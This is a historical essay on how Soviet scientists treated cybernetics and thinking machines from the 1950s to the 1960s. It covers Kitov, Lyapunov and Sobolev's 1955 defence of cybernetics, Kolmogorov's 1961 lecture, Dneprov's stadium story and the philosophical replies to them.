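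The ministry and the Academy were competing for the right to mass-produce their designs, which gave the ministry a commercial sort of reason to keep its work secret from the Academy. In 1955 an engineer at the Academy's institute complained that he and his colleagues knew more about foreign research than about the work at the ministry's bureau. The rivalry also affected the supply of parts. The Academy's BESM needed cathode-ray tubes for its memory, but these went mainly to the ministry's STRELA. Until it got the right tubes, the BESM ran at about 1,000 operations a second, and with them it reached 7,000 to 8,000. The ministry won the contest for production in 1954, and *Strela-1, the First Soviet computer* (2006) describes the STRELA as "a political success but a technological failure".

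In July 1954 the Academy declassified the existence of the BESM, showed it to a delegation from India and asked the Central Committee for permission to announce it. The ministry objected, and the Party officials postponed the announcement. That December Panov, by now deputy director of the Academy's institute, protested in a classified report. To claim that the Soviet Union had no electronic computers, he wrote, was almost like claiming that it had no railways or electricity. He also used the fear of spies to argue against the ministry, warning that if the Soviet Union hid its computers, its East European allies would ask the West for help and let Western agents into their institutes. His report did not persuade the authorities. Soviet delegates first acknowledged the machines publicly in October 1955, at a conference in Darmstadt, West Germany.

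Two young engineers in Bruk's laboratory wanted to use computers for peaceful work. The laboratory had a copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, and several of its staff had read it. Mikhail Kartsev told a seminar at the Energy Institute in November 1954 that "we" were less interested in military uses of the machines than in much wider ones. Nikolai Matiukhin, who had led the construction of the M-1, wanted to use them for economic planning. He reported that the Douglas aircraft company had used an IBM computer to distribute several thousand specialists among its government orders in a little over an hour, a job that would have taken administrators months. He thought a socialist state, whose plan had the force of law, should do far more of this. He had searched the 1954 issues of two Soviet economics journals and found nothing on the subject.

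Neither man got his wish. In 1957 Matiukhin joined a group designing a computer network for air defence, and late that year Kartsev took charge of a computer for radar systems. Both stayed in military computing. Hostility to cybernetics was already fading in 1957, which suggests that it was not the main obstacle. Their old laboratory did begin work on a computer for economic planning in the late 1950s.

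Ideology still had some effect on economics. At the same seminar Viktor Taft, a specialist in electrical circuits, cited Stalin's view that most economic laws hold only for a particular historical period, and concluded that statistical methods could not be relied on in economics as they could in natural science. Biology was more vulnerable to ideological objections. An economist could use a computer to compare transport plans without claiming that the economy is a computer, but a physiologist who wanted to model a nerve had to say that the machine and the nerve have something in common, which engineers had agreed to call absurd. Biologists would probably have waited for computers behind the physicists and rocket designers anyway, but they also lacked an acceptable way to ask for them.

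### Belief or protection

In Nautilus, Gerovitch writes that computer specialists "paid lip service" to the campaign in their political education sessions and then went back to building military systems. This is probably right about the campaign, but it doesn't show that they privately thought computers were like brains. They could have found the newspapers' talk of cannibals and obscurantists ridiculous and still thought that a cabinet of unreliable vacuum tubes had little in common with a brain.

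Lebedev and Keldysh may not have been candid in their report, even though it was secret. They were writing in Stalin's last full year for the officials who controlled the money. A sentence disowning the brain analogy did them no harm and removed a possible objection to the request that followed, so they had reason to write it whether or not they believed it. Better evidence of what they believed would be a private remark, a reason they did not take from the press, or an opinion they kept after it stopped being useful.

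The Energy Institute's seminar provides evidence of this kind about some of their colleagues. Pospelov and Fet print the transcript. The speakers discussed a report by the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, who wanted to defend cybernetics against its critics. Stalin had been dead for twenty months, but the 1954 philosophical dictionary still condemned cybernetics.

Eduard Meerovich, a theorist of electrodynamics, said in that discussion that if one replaced "memory" with "storage" or "depot", Wiener's analogies would disappear and the words would still have the same meaning. Gerovitch quotes this to explain why engineers changed their terms. In the full transcript, Meerovich is arguing against Wiener. He thought loose wording made the comparison with the brain persuasive, and he endorsed a French Marxist journal's description of cybernetics as a falsification of science. He seems to have rejected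 the analogy sincerely rather than as a pretence, though he was speaking before colleagues and a stenographer.

Kartsev replied that it was no accident that people spoke of a computer's "memory" and not its "warehouse". An excavator may replace 12,000 diggers, but diggers move earth, while a human calculator works on numbers in his head and produces another number. Kartsev supposed that the brain must hold some material image of these abstractions, as the machine does. He concluded that a machine could take over any work done with a finite number of concepts under definite rules, however complicated the rules. He correctly expected good machine translation, but was wrong to say that a machine would never write a novel.

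Other speakers denied the likeness between computers and the brain for technical reasons, which suggests they meant it. Nikolai Lenov, who had designed one of the laboratory's analogue machines, described a chess program that looked three moves ahead. He said it would need 16 minutes per move and would play very badly. He argued that a good program would require a complete theory of chess, so a machine could not, even in principle, replace the work of the brain. Kartsev objected that Lenov was confusing the limits of existing machines with limits of principle. Kartsev was right, since an IBM computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 without any such theory. But Lenov had reached his mistaken conclusion by calculation, not by following the newspapers.

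Among his reasons, Taft cited both Stalin and the history of the sewing machine, which inventors had held back for years by trying to copy the movements of the human hand. He accepted autopilots and self-guiding shells, and said that "cybernetics" began only where Wiener generalised from such devices to organisms and societies. Nikolai Ovchinnikov, from the Institute of Philosophy, replied that science begins where generalisation begins. Taft took a stricter position than the philosopher, which suggests that he was not only protecting himself.

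Near the end of the discussion, a man named Murzin argued that the truly materialist position was that people could build a machine that thinks, a claim the engineers had been avoiding. The stenographer recorded him as a lieutenant colonel, but Pospelov and Fet could not identify him. Murzin imagined a machine that would start with its connections unformed, like a newborn child, and develop its own reflexes from what its sensors took in. Ovchinnikov, citing Engels, replied that even a mechanism that reproduced every process in the brain would not capture all of thought, which has a social history. The chairman then closed the discussion.

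Murzin's speech shows that by late 1954 someone could defend thinking machines in an Academy seminar, so the engineers who still rejected them there probably did not do so out of fear alone. Lebedev and Keldysh, by contrast, were asking for money under Stalin in 1952, and they gave no argument for their denial. It is good evidence of what an applicant had to write but very weak evidence of what either man thought about the brain.

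## How cybernetics became respectable, 1952–1960

The Energy Institute seminar of November 1954 was part of a lecture tour. Since 1953 Lyapunov and his former student Anatoly Kitov, an artillery officer, had been explaining cybernetics to Moscow's research institutes. Party officials had advised them to do this before publishing a defence of the subject. The defence appeared in *Voprosy filosofii* in 1955, two years after the same journal printed an article by "Materialist".

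### A book in a closed library

Kitov served as an anti-aircraft officer in the war and graduated from an artillery academy in 1950 with a gold medal. The army then sent him to Special Design Bureau No. 245, where the ministry was building the STRELA, to look for military uses for computers. Peters writes that Kitov found a single copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the bureau's secret library in 1952, though a short biography by Yury Revich, printed in Flores's *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022), gives the year as 1951. Kitov concluded that cybernetics was "a serious, important science". He had more reason than most to keep this view to himself, because his father had hidden his past as an officer in the White army, which fought the Bolsheviks in the civil war.

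Kitov took his opinion to Lyapunov, who had taught at the academy. Lyapunov urged him to write an article and promised to co-sign it, and Kitov wrote the draft in the secret library. Lyapunov then suggested a third author, the mathematician Sergei Sobolev, who chaired the department of computational mathematics at Moscow University. Sobolev was also deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy, and according to T-invariant he supervised the calculations for enriching isotopes. Kitov and Lyapunov visited him at his country house, where he discussed the draft and agreed to add his name, though nobody knows how much of the article he wrote.

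### Three years from draft to print

T-invariant connects the delay with Sobolev, since the article came out only after someone of his standing had joined. Peters gives the Party more importance. He writes that Kitov and Lyapunov went to the journal "sometime in 1952" and that the editors agreed to print the article if the Party gave permission. The editors may have wanted a debate, or expected a refusal and preferred that someone else deliver it. Officials in the Central Committee's science department agreed that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but they said that "an instantaneous split is not possible" and advised the two men to give some public lectures first.

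If Peters has the date right, Party officials conceded the point while Stalin was alive, and the journal printed "Materialist" afterwards. But the visit may have happened later than Peters thinks, because officials could have said this much more safely after Stalin died in March 1953, and Revich dates the start of the lectures to the middle of that year.

The memoirs that Shilov and Kitov collected describe some of the lectures. One former student remembered Kitov, then a major, speaking to a packed hall at Moscow University in 1953. In spring 1954 Kitov defended cybernetics before the Moscow Mathematical Society. The lectures changed the article. Its acknowledgments include audiences at the university's biology department, the Steklov Mathematical Institute and the Academy's computer institute, and it cites a magazine piece from January 1955. The text published in 1955 was therefore more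 than an unrevised draft from three years earlier, and many likely objectors had already argued with its authors in person.

### Information as a quantity

Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov defined cybernetics as a collection of theories, hypotheses and viewpoints about control and communication in automatic machines and living organisms. They divided it into information theory, the theory of electronic computers, and the theory of automatic control, including feedback. They left out human society. Peters notes that they made the computer their main example, whereas Wiener had relied more on self-correcting devices such as the gun turret.

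Their central concept was information, which they defined as data about the result of an event that nobody knew in advance. If a source can send n equally likely messages, each message carries log n units. With logarithms to base 2, a coin toss gives one unit and the throw of a die about 2.6. When the possible results have different probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the amount is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

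H is zero when one result is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only 0.47 units per toss, because its results are seldom surprising. The formula is Shannon's. The authors cite the 1953 Russian edition but give his paper its original title.

They then used information to explain control. In any controlled system, a small amount of energy carrying a message directs a much larger amount. A telephone call can stop a factory, and the effect does not depend on how much electricity the call uses. They compared information with energy, a concept that had let physicists describe very different phenomena in common terms and reject false ideas such as perpetual motion. The comparison was ambitious, since by their own account the field had not yet settled its scope.

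### The computer and the brain

The authors thought two features made a computer more than a calculator. It can choose its next step according to the results so far. It also stores its program as numbers in the same memory as its data, so it can alter its own instructions as it runs. They also adopted Wiener's comparison of a nerve cell with a relay, but warned that it greatly simplified how a cell fires.

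Their reply to the argument from Pavlov was more original. "Materialist" had said that people differ from machines because they respond to words, which Pavlov called the second signal system. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov accepted that speech separates human thought from animal thought, but found a "quite primitive semblance of a language" in a computer's commands and memory addresses. They also claimed, and anyone with access to a computer could check, that a programmer could make a machine acquire something like a conditioned reflex. The more often the machine received a signal, the more reliably it would respond, and after a long interval it would forget the response.

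They also described limits on machines. They noted that the brain's wiring varies at random in its details and that the brain keeps working when single cells die, while one failed part among hundreds of thousands could stop a computer. This was true of computers in 1955 but not of machines in general, since engineers can now delete many connections from an artificial neural network with little loss. They also wrote that a machine would never fully match the brain's capacity to develop itself, and that machines would never replace the brain, just as an excavator does not replace hands. They explained why the brain differed from existing computers, but not why the difference had to last. They still saw "boundless prospects" for computers as instruments of thought.

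The word "never" may have been partly tactical. I. M. Lisovsky, who worked at the Academy's computer institute, recalls in Shilov and Kitov's volume that Kitov's 1956 book on computers covered problems of artificial intelligence. But Kitov could have believed that a machine might solve such problems and still never equal a brain.

### Replying to the philosophers

The three authors answered the charge of mechanicism by accepting the principle behind it. They wrote of a "fundamental, qualitative difference" between human thought and the workings of a computer, and promised to resist simplistic, mechanistic uses of the analogy. They compared nerves with circuits "from a functional point of view", meaning by what the two do, without claiming that they are the same kind of thing. This is a reasonable scientific position, and it gave hostile philosophers little to quote against them.

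They answered the charge of idealism by writing that modelling the processes of the nervous system on electronic machines was "in itself profoundly materialistic". The thought is that if a physical device can reproduce part of thinking, that part needs no soul. "Materialist" had praised La Mettrie for the same reason. The argument is a good reply to the charge, but it is no evidence that the analogy between machines and the nervous system is true, because a false theory can also be materialistic.

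The only line of Wiener's that the authors quoted was one that was harder to defend, his remark that information is neither matter nor energy. They explained it as meaning that a computer's ability to "think" comes from the program people put into it, not from the machine's construction. This reading reduces Wiener's general statement about information to an uncontroversial fact about computers. Peters sees the quotation as a way of joining cybernetics to Soviet materialism. It also let the authors publicly explain an embarrassing sentence on their own terms.

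The article ends with politics. The authors correctly reported Wiener's call for a different kind of society, which "Materialist" had left out. They also made him sound more Marxist than he was, with phrases about a chaotic capitalist market condemning people of average ability to extinction. They accused "some of our philosophers" of rejecting a science because of the noise foreign journalists made about it. They suggested that reactionaries abroad might have organised the idealistic interpretation of cybernetics to mislead Soviet scientists and slow their work. They gave no evidence, and Peters doubts that they believed it. The suggestion used the campaign's own method against it, because a philosopher who kept attacking cybernetics now risked looking like a dupe of the Americans.

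The article relies on formulas, Pavlov and an American critic of capitalism, and does not quote Marx or Lenin. A Czech journal published a free translation, *Základní rysy kybernetiky*, a year later, in 1956.

### Kolman's argument from the enemy's budget

The next article in the issue was "What Is Cybernetics?" by Ernst Kolman, an unlikely ally. Kolman, a Bolshevik philosopher with some mathematical training, had denounced the founders of the Moscow school of mathematics and defended Lysenko. He had also spent time in a labour camp after the war for departing from the Party line on Marxism.

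He had already made his main argument in a lecture at Moscow University in 1954. He conceded that reactionaries used cybernetics to freshen up bourgeois sociology, but argued that they would not found institutes, hold international congresses and publish journals merely to discredit Pavlov, since there were cheaper ways to produce propaganda. This is a fair objection to the idea that cybernetics was only propaganda, but it is little evidence that the theory was correct, because governments and universities also spend money on mistakes.

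In the article, Kolman gave cybernetics a longer and more Russian history. He began with the French physicist Ampère in 1843 and included the St Petersburg engineer Odhner and the mathematicians Chebyshev and Krylov. He placed Wiener at Columbia University, although Wiener had worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology since 1919. Peters suspects Kolman did this deliberately to connect Wiener with a university known for its Russian studies, but a slip seems more likely. A philosopher with Kolman's record could give the mathematicians the political protection they lacked, because nobody could easily accuse him of being soft on bourgeois science.

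### What had changed by 1955

Soviet views of thinking machines changed much less than Soviet views of cybernetics. "Materialist" had written that a computer can act only on people's instructions. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov likewise credited its abilities to its programmers and denied that it could replace the brain. They disagreed with him about whether a partial likeness between computers and brains was worth studying. New evidence about brains therefore explains little of the reversal on cybernetics. The new evidence was about the usefulness of computers, which the critics had never denied.

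Access to Wiener's book explains why Kitov started the defence. He knew the press's account of the book, read the original and found that the two did not match. But reading the book was not enough to change a critic's mind, since "Materialist" had read it too. Stalin's death better explains the timing of the defence. Kitov had his argument by 1952 at the latest, but lectured openly on it only after March 1953. The article came out some months before Khrushchev denounced Stalin in February 1956, so its authors published before the Thaw was secure.

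Krushanov emphasises the armed forces. Wiener's work on anti-aircraft fire interested Soviet officers, who also had the easiest access to the closed collections. Military standing also protected the defenders of cybernetics. A journalist could safely call an American professor a cannibal, but not the deputy head of the atomic institute. Because the same employers provided both the book and the protection, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Most likely, reading the book persuaded Kitov, and the change of regime and Sobolev's rank got his argument into print. Many later converts may simply have followed the journal, as others had in 1953.

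### Official recognition

Marchuk, in *Role of Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov in Development of Electronic Computers*, credits the article with starting a nationwide discussion. He was writing a tribute, but official acceptance did follow quickly. A Russian edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out in 1958, though Krushanov dates it to 1959. In 1959, five years after the philosophical dictionary's attack, a new volume of the *Great Medical Encyclopedia* included an entry by Yu. Shreyder that neutrally defined cybernetics as the science of the general laws of control processes.

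In 1959, the Academy's governing body created a Scientific Council on Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an engineer-admiral and academician who had been a deputy minister of defence in the mid-1950s. It began with eight sections: mathematics, engineering, economics, mathematical machines, biology, linguistics, reliability theory and a "special" section for military work. That autumn Kitov sent Khrushchev a plan for a national computer network and lost his post over it, so official approval of cybernetics did not protect every cyberneticist.

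Wiener visited the Soviet Union in June 1960. Gerovitch's page for his book has a photograph of Wiener in Moscow with Lyapunov and the biophysicist Gleb Frank. Peters compares Wiener's reception to a prophet's return home. Wiener's father, who translated Tolstoy into English, came from Białystok, which had belonged to the Russian Empire.

### Shelter for other sciences

In Baltic Worlds, Gerovitch describes a movement of scientists and engineers in the late 1950s who admired the computer as an objective source of truth and used cybernetics to attack the dogmas of Stalinist science. Cybernetics also had supporters with little interest in computers. Its name was of practical use to scientists whose own fields had suffered from those dogmas.

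Linguistics shows how this worked. Structural linguists study a language as a system of formal relations between signs, and officials had held back their work in the Stalin years. In 1955 Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov put automatic translation first on their list of cybernetic technologies. A machine cannot translate without some formal description of grammar, so linguists could now present writing one as a technical requirement. Berg's Council gave such work its own section, and people began to speak of "cybernetic linguistics".

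Genetics was in greater danger, because Lysenko kept his power in Soviet biology until the mid-1960s. But cyberneticists studied how organisms store and transmit information, and heredity is easy to describe as a message that passes from parents to offspring. Biologists could discuss it this way among mathematicians, whom Lysenko did not control. Sobolev and Lyapunov challenged Lysenko's monopoly in biology and argued for the wider relevance of cybernetics in a paper printed in a Czech journal as *Kybernetika a přírodověda* (1959), "Cybernetics and Natural Science". Lyapunov also moved to the new science town near Novosibirsk, where researchers had more freedom than in Moscow.

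The Council could offer researchers practical support as well as a label. M. O. Zimirev (2023), who studied its work in the 1960s and 1970s, finds that it had influence in government departments and fought for laboratories, equipment and trained staff. It also helped bring mathematical statistics and computers into biology, linguistics and economics. Biologists, who had no acceptable way to ask for computer time in the early 1950s, now had one. Other fields also used cybernetics this way, including non-Pavlovian schools of physiology, which became "psychological cybernetics".

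This shelter makes Soviet enthusiasm for cybernetics weaker evidence of what scientists thought about machines and brains. A geneticist or a linguist had good reason to praise the field whether or not he believed that a computer resembles a brain. The variety of fields involved also made cybernetics hard to define. In 1958 Kitov, Lyapunov and Sobolev published an article listing four definitions then in use, one of which included human society, which they had left out three years before. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, who took part in the movement, apologised for "a complete cybernetics", meaning a mess, after he put a letter to Lyapunov in the wrong envelope.

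## The debate on whether a machine can think, 1961–1968

On 6 April 1961 Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of modern probability theory, told an audience at Moscow University that he saw no obstacle in principle to building a machine that thinks. In 1955, by contrast, the defenders of cybernetics had written that a machine would never replace the brain. Kolmogorov had prepared the lecture, "Automata and Life", for the staff and graduate students of his faculty, but it became a public event. That autumn the magazine *Tekhnika – molodezhi* (Technology for Youth) printed a popular account of it by his colleague N. G. Rychkova. The Czech philosopher Ladislav Tondl (1963), in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* ("On the Discussion of the Prospects of Cybernetics"), reports that the lecture met with both great sympathy and very strong resistance.

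Kolmogorov's opponents answered him with arguments, often in the same books. The anthology *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kolman and Pekelis, 1968) printed his lecture next to a long reply by Kolman, the philosopher who had defended cybernetics in 1955.

### Defining thought by what it does

Friedrich Engels had defined life as a form of existence of protein bodies. Kolmogorov said this was correct for as long as people knew only life on Earth, but that space travel had made it possible to meet living, thinking beings made of something else. (Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth six days after the lecture.) Kolmogorov asked why a highly organised being should not look like a film of mould spread over rocks. To recognise such a being, people would need a definition of life that did not mention protein.

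He proposed defining thought by what a system can do, and gave the example of a material system that could sensibly discuss problems of modern science or literature. If such a system counts as thinking, he concluded, then people can in principle create artificial thinking beings. A critic can accept this reasoning but reject the definition.

Kolmogorov adopted the definition partly because it answers the solipsist, who believes in no mind but his own. Nobody can look inside another person's mind, so people infer from behaviour that others think and feel. He also imagined an observer with no sympathy for human beings, who watches them as we watch ants. In the evening a crowd gathers, a few people climb on a platform and move about erratically, the others sit quietly, and then everyone leaves. The observer would have to work out what was happening from the behaviour alone. Kolmogorov regarded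 this approach as continuing Pavlov's programme, which had dispensed with guesses about what an animal feels.

The argument from solipsism is weaker for machines than for people. We know that other people have brains like ours and learned to speak as we did, so their behaviour is not our only evidence that they think. Tondl raised a related objection to the English mathematician Alan Turing, who had proposed in 1950 to ask whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Tondl pointed out that a machine does not think merely because somebody is convinced that it does. Kolmogorov thought Turing's question was simple and quite good but too narrow, since an intelligent being need not resemble a human.

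Some critics tried to settle the matter by defining a machine as something people make that cannot have purposes of its own. Kolmogorov replied that it was hardly intelligent to avoid an interesting question by restricting the meaning of a word.

Other critics appealed to Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic allows questions that cannot be answered within it. They concluded that a machine can only work inside such a system, while a human being can think up the answer. Kolmogorov replied that they were comparing the machine with an imaginary person who can answer every question and calculate without limit. To become like that, he joked, humanity would have to colonize the stars and hand down its unfinished calculations from one generation to the next. Tondl added that people have no method for problems without an algorithm either, and rely on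 approximation and trial and error, which a machine can also use. This is a good reply, because Gödel's theorem does not by itself show that people can do anything that machines cannot.

### How large a mind has to be

Critics also said that the brain was too complex to copy. Kolmogorov classified numbers by what a person can do with that many circuit elements. A number is small if a person can go through every possible circuit with that many elements, medium if they can go through only the elements, one at a time, and large if they cannot list even the elements but can invent a notation for them.

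Circuits multiply very quickly. Three switches have 2³ = 8 combinations of positions, and in each of them a circuit either passes current or does not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible arrangements. A patient person could write them all down. Five switches have 32 combinations, which gives 2³², or 4,294,967,296 arrangements. Kolmogorov's rough limits were these:

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
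| Small | 3 | 10 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| Large | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10 to the power 10¹⁰ |

He concluded that no technology would ever search through every case when the number of cases is large, even though it is finite. Minds and machines therefore both have to work without exhaustive search. He said that the dialectic of the large number, not the dialectic of infinity, matters in the study of life.

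Writers such as Rovensky, Uemov and Uemova had claimed that the brain has infinitely many properties. Tondl argued that this is true of any material object, but that the brain can respond to given situations in only a finite number of ways. He put the number of nerve cells in the cortex at about 10¹⁰, which is a medium number for a machine. Kolmogorov believed that conscious thought needs far fewer elements than the whole brain contains, because it handles little information. He guessed that a slalom skier processes more information in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of intense thought, but he offered no measurements.

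### A sceptic in practice

Kolmogorov doubted that existing machines came anywhere near thought. Olessia Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023) places him among the optimists but also quotes him calling himself "a big sceptic" in practice. He also said that it was wrong to "hide behind the fact that there is no dialectic in the machine". Marxist philosophers held that thought develops through contradictions, whereas a computer follows formal logic. Kolmogorov objected to using this difference as a reason not to investigate, though he did not claim that computers were dialectical.

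He told his audience that cybernetics had studied two extremes, the conditioned reflex and formal logic, and almost nothing in between. He suggested that flawless machine translation might be possible only to and from Latin, because the grammars of living languages were not exact enough. He made fun of a speaker at the Moscow House of Writers who wanted to hand medicine over to engineers because differential equations describe the body's cycles.

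Kolmogorov's correspondence suggests that this modesty was not a concession to the censors. When Berg, who headed the Academy's Council on Cybernetics, inquired about the lecture, Kolmogorov replied that he expected great disputes. He thought the alarm over Rychkova's account came from his own theses, not from her writing, in which he found nothing criminal. He added that if Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, considered early publication quite impermissible, the editors would listen to him. The account appeared that October and November.

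Kolmogorov sent a copy of the letter to Lyapunov, Berg's deputy, with a covering note saying he had begun to doubt whether it was wise to tell Berg that the real successes of cybernetics were modest. He had thought this point through carefully, he wrote, but had meant it for discussion among cyberneticists. So he considered it risky to express his scepticism to the field's chief patron, and had no reason to feign it.

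### Fourteen hundred people in a stadium

Kolmogorov argued that a system of very many elements, each of which does only arithmetic, can acquire qualitatively new properties. Anatoly Dneprov (1961) imagined such a system made of people in his story *The Game*, published in the May issue of *Znanie – sila* (Knowledge Is Power), and drew the opposite conclusion. He probably wrote the story before Kolmogorov's lecture, since magazines go to press weeks ahead. Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mitskevich, a physicist and former military intelligence officer who headed a department at *Tekhnika – molodezhi*, the magazine that printed Kolmogorov's ideas.

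In the story, Professor Zarubin invites the 1,400 delegates at a congress of young mathematicians to play a "purely mathematical game" at the Lenin Stadium in Moscow. He seats them in numbered blocks on the grass and explains the rules three times. Each player receives a string of 0s and 1s from a neighbour, does a small sum or cuts the string short, and passes on the result. The narrator keeps the first four digits of each string and drops the rest. In three hours he handles at least seventy numbers without knowing what they mean. A student from Saratov gets bored and dizzy and slips away early.

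The next day Zarubin reads out a sentence in Portuguese, a language nobody in the hall knows, and announces that the players translated it into Russian. In English the result is "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should be "effort", but it came out wrong because one of them had left. The players had acted as the parts of a Ural, a Soviet computer then in serial production. The Georgian delegation stored the program, the Ukrainians held the rules of grammar and the Russians held the dictionary. Zarubin asks whether machines can think, and the hall roars "No!"

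One delegate, Anton Golovin, objects that nobody expects a single nerve cell to have thoughts, since thought is the joint product of many cells. Zarubin replies that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the players knew about, rather like Hegel's world reason. Golovin sits down, and Zarubin concludes that even the best imitation of thinking is not thinking, and that thinking is a higher form of the motion of living matter.

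Nineteen years later the American philosopher John Searle published a similar argument, known as the Chinese room. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for matching Chinese characters with others. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he gives answers that read like a native speaker's, though he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the program deals only with the shapes of symbols.

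A common answer to Searle, which is also Golovin's, is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system of man, rules and paper may understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of this answer reply that a second understanding might exist in the man's head without his knowing it, and philosophers still disagree about whether this makes sense.

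Dneprov could not use Searle's reply that one person might memorize the whole program, because each player in the stadium holds only a tiny part of it. Zarubin merely ridicules Golovin's point without answering it. A choir can sing a chord that no single singer sings, and the chord does not exist apart from the singers. In the same way, the players together produced a translation that none of them produced alone. If a whole could not think because its parts understand nothing, brains could not think either. Zarubin's appeal to living matter does not help him, because his machine consisted entirely of living people.

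He is still right that nobody and nothing understood the Portuguese sentence. A program that looks up words in a dictionary and applies grammar rules could not answer a question about the sentence, so it would also have failed Kolmogorov's test of discussing literature. Searle made the case harder for Kolmogorov's side by supposing that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. The game also had only 1,400 players, about one for every seven million nerve cells in Tondl's estimate, so we can learn little from the story about what a very large system could do.

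Zarubin also misuses Turing, who did not believe that one must become a machine to find out whether machines think. Turing mentioned that view as an extreme form of an objection to his test, and dismissed it as solipsism.

The idea of having people act as switches recurs in the "China brain", a philosophical example in which the population of China imitates the workings of a brain. MDWiki's *Anatoly Dneprov (writer)* treats the story as a forerunner of both this example and Searle's. Russian philosophers rediscovered the story only after one of them, Alexander Dobrokhotov, described its plot in an interview but could not remember its author.

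### What a machine gets from its builder

Kirtchik finds that Soviet opponents of the man-machine analogy relied mainly on two arguments, which they repeated in many publications. One was that machines cannot create, because a computer only recombines patterns that people have put into it.

Kolmogorov gave the best evidence that this was true of the machines of his day. He explained how programs of the time "composed" music. The engineer stores about 70 songs as numbers. The machine takes four notes, searches for songs that contain those four notes in the same order, picks one at random and copies the note that follows. Then it repeats the search with the latest four notes. If it matches seven notes at a time, it usually finds only one song and plays that to the end. If it matches only two, so many songs fit that the result is a jumble. Some writers seriously claimed that raising the number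 of matched notes made the machine more classical and lowering it produced jazz. Kolmogorov said that such programs imitated only the outward features of music, because nobody could yet say how a being that needs music differs from one that does not.

Berg drew a much stronger conclusion in 1962, writing that machines do not think and never will, because only the combinations of living nerve cells that form the human brain can think. In 1963 he and Kolman edited *Possible and Impossible in Cybernetics*, which opened with Kolmogorov's lecture and closed with Berg's article "Cybernetics in the Service of Communism".

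Five years later Berg and colleagues extended the old argument that a machine owes its abilities to its designers. They applied it even to machines that write their own programs, find a shorter method than the one they started with, reject a badly posed problem or build better copies of themselves. This would rule out too much, because parents and teachers also shape a child's mind, but nobody credits them with every idea the child later has. Dneprov has his character Golovin give this answer while arguing with a friend before Zarubin's lecture. When the friend boasts that he composed his own program, Golovin says that he doubts it, and that a large machine could do the same.

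Berg and colleagues also admitted that such predictions had a poor record. The French physiologist Cossa had written in 1955 that a machine could not learn, move from the concrete to the abstract or exercise criticism, and by 1968 they considered most of this out of date. Yet they protected their own denial by definition, writing that if scientists one day grew an artificial organism with a mind, there would be no reason to call it a machine. Kolmogorov had objected to this kind of answer in his lecture.

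Kolman made some of the same points but conceded more. He countered Kolmogorov with Kolmogorov's own statement in the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* that machines perform only auxiliary operations for purposes that people set. But he granted that science might one day describe feelings, will and character formally, and that nothing fundamental would then prevent a machine from reproducing them. He asked only that people call this a hypothesis. Kolmogorov had claimed that this was possible in principle but denied that anyone had yet achieved it, so the two men disagreed less than the tone of Kolman's reply suggests.

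Kolman had a better argument about meaning. He wrote that an automaton, however much freedom people give it, only performs physical actions, which become ideas when a person interprets them. A calculator that shows "4" has not thought about the number four, and the display means four only to somebody who reads it. The argument does not depend on Marxism, and Searle later made much the same point. It leaves open whether symbols could get their meaning from something other than a human reader, such as a machine that used them to find its way around the world.

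Tondl reports that Ivan Artobolevsky, an academician who worked on the theory of machines, and A. E. Kobrinsky took a different view. They expected automata to solve more and more intellectual problems but in their own way, so that the difference between people and machines would grow. Tondl compared this with the history of tools. The first stone hammer copied a fist, while a steam hammer does the work far better and looks much less like one. The argument is sound against anyone who expects machines to think just as people do, but Kolmogorov did not expect that and was willing to accept even mould as a possible partner in conversation.

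### Thought as a social product

The other standard argument, which the philosopher Ovchinnikov had used at the Energy Institute in 1954, was that thought has a social history, so copying a brain would not reproduce all of it. Berg and colleagues wrote that it makes no sense to speak of intelligence outside society. The idea also had support in psychology. Before the war, Lev Vygotsky had described a child's mental development as an essentially social activity, and Kirtchik notes that his theory dominated Soviet psychology well into the 1970s.

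The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov developed this argument furthest. In 1966 he, Aleksandr Arsen'ev and Vasily Davydov published an essay on machines, people and cybernetics. They argued that Western engineers and mathematicians were confused about the relation between man and machine because they did not see it as a relation between people. Machines are part of what Kirtchik translates as "the material body of civilization", through which people deal with one another. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether the machine thinks, because intelligence belongs to the people who have worked and spoken together for generations and have stored the results in things, including machines.

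In 1968 Ilyenkov included a satire, "The Mystery of the Black Box", in his book *On Idols and Ideals*. Kirtchik reads it as an attack on the idea that a computer's two-valued logic, which excludes contradiction, could match dialectical thought, and she names Kolmogorov as one of its targets. This argument confuses the logic of a computer's circuits with the content the computer can process. Its switches never contradict one another, but they can store contradictory statements, compare them and print both. A philosopher's nerve cells presumably also obey consistent physical laws while he thinks about contradictions.

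Ilyenkov's case for the social origin of thought is stronger, and a person can accept it without accepting anything else in Marx. If it is right, a machine alone in a laboratory would not think as people do, even with perfect copies of nerve cells. But that would not rule out a machine that learned from people. A child joins a culture by taking part in it, and Ilyenkov needed a reason why no machine could do so, even partly. A critic in his tradition might say that a machine can take in what people have written but cannot share the needs and work that gave rise to it. Engineers have since made this a practical question by training language models on human writing.

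Yury Lotman, the leading figure of the Tartu–Moscow school of semiotics (the study of signs), started his research from the social view of thought. In a 1977 article, "Brain – Text – Culture – Artificial Intelligence", he proposed that a theory of artificial intelligence should begin with culture, the collective mind, rather than the individual mind. According to Kirtchik, Lotman and Ilyenkov both believed that intelligence exists in dialogue and develops through contradiction. Lotman readily used the vocabulary of cybernetics, so he did not object to the field itself.

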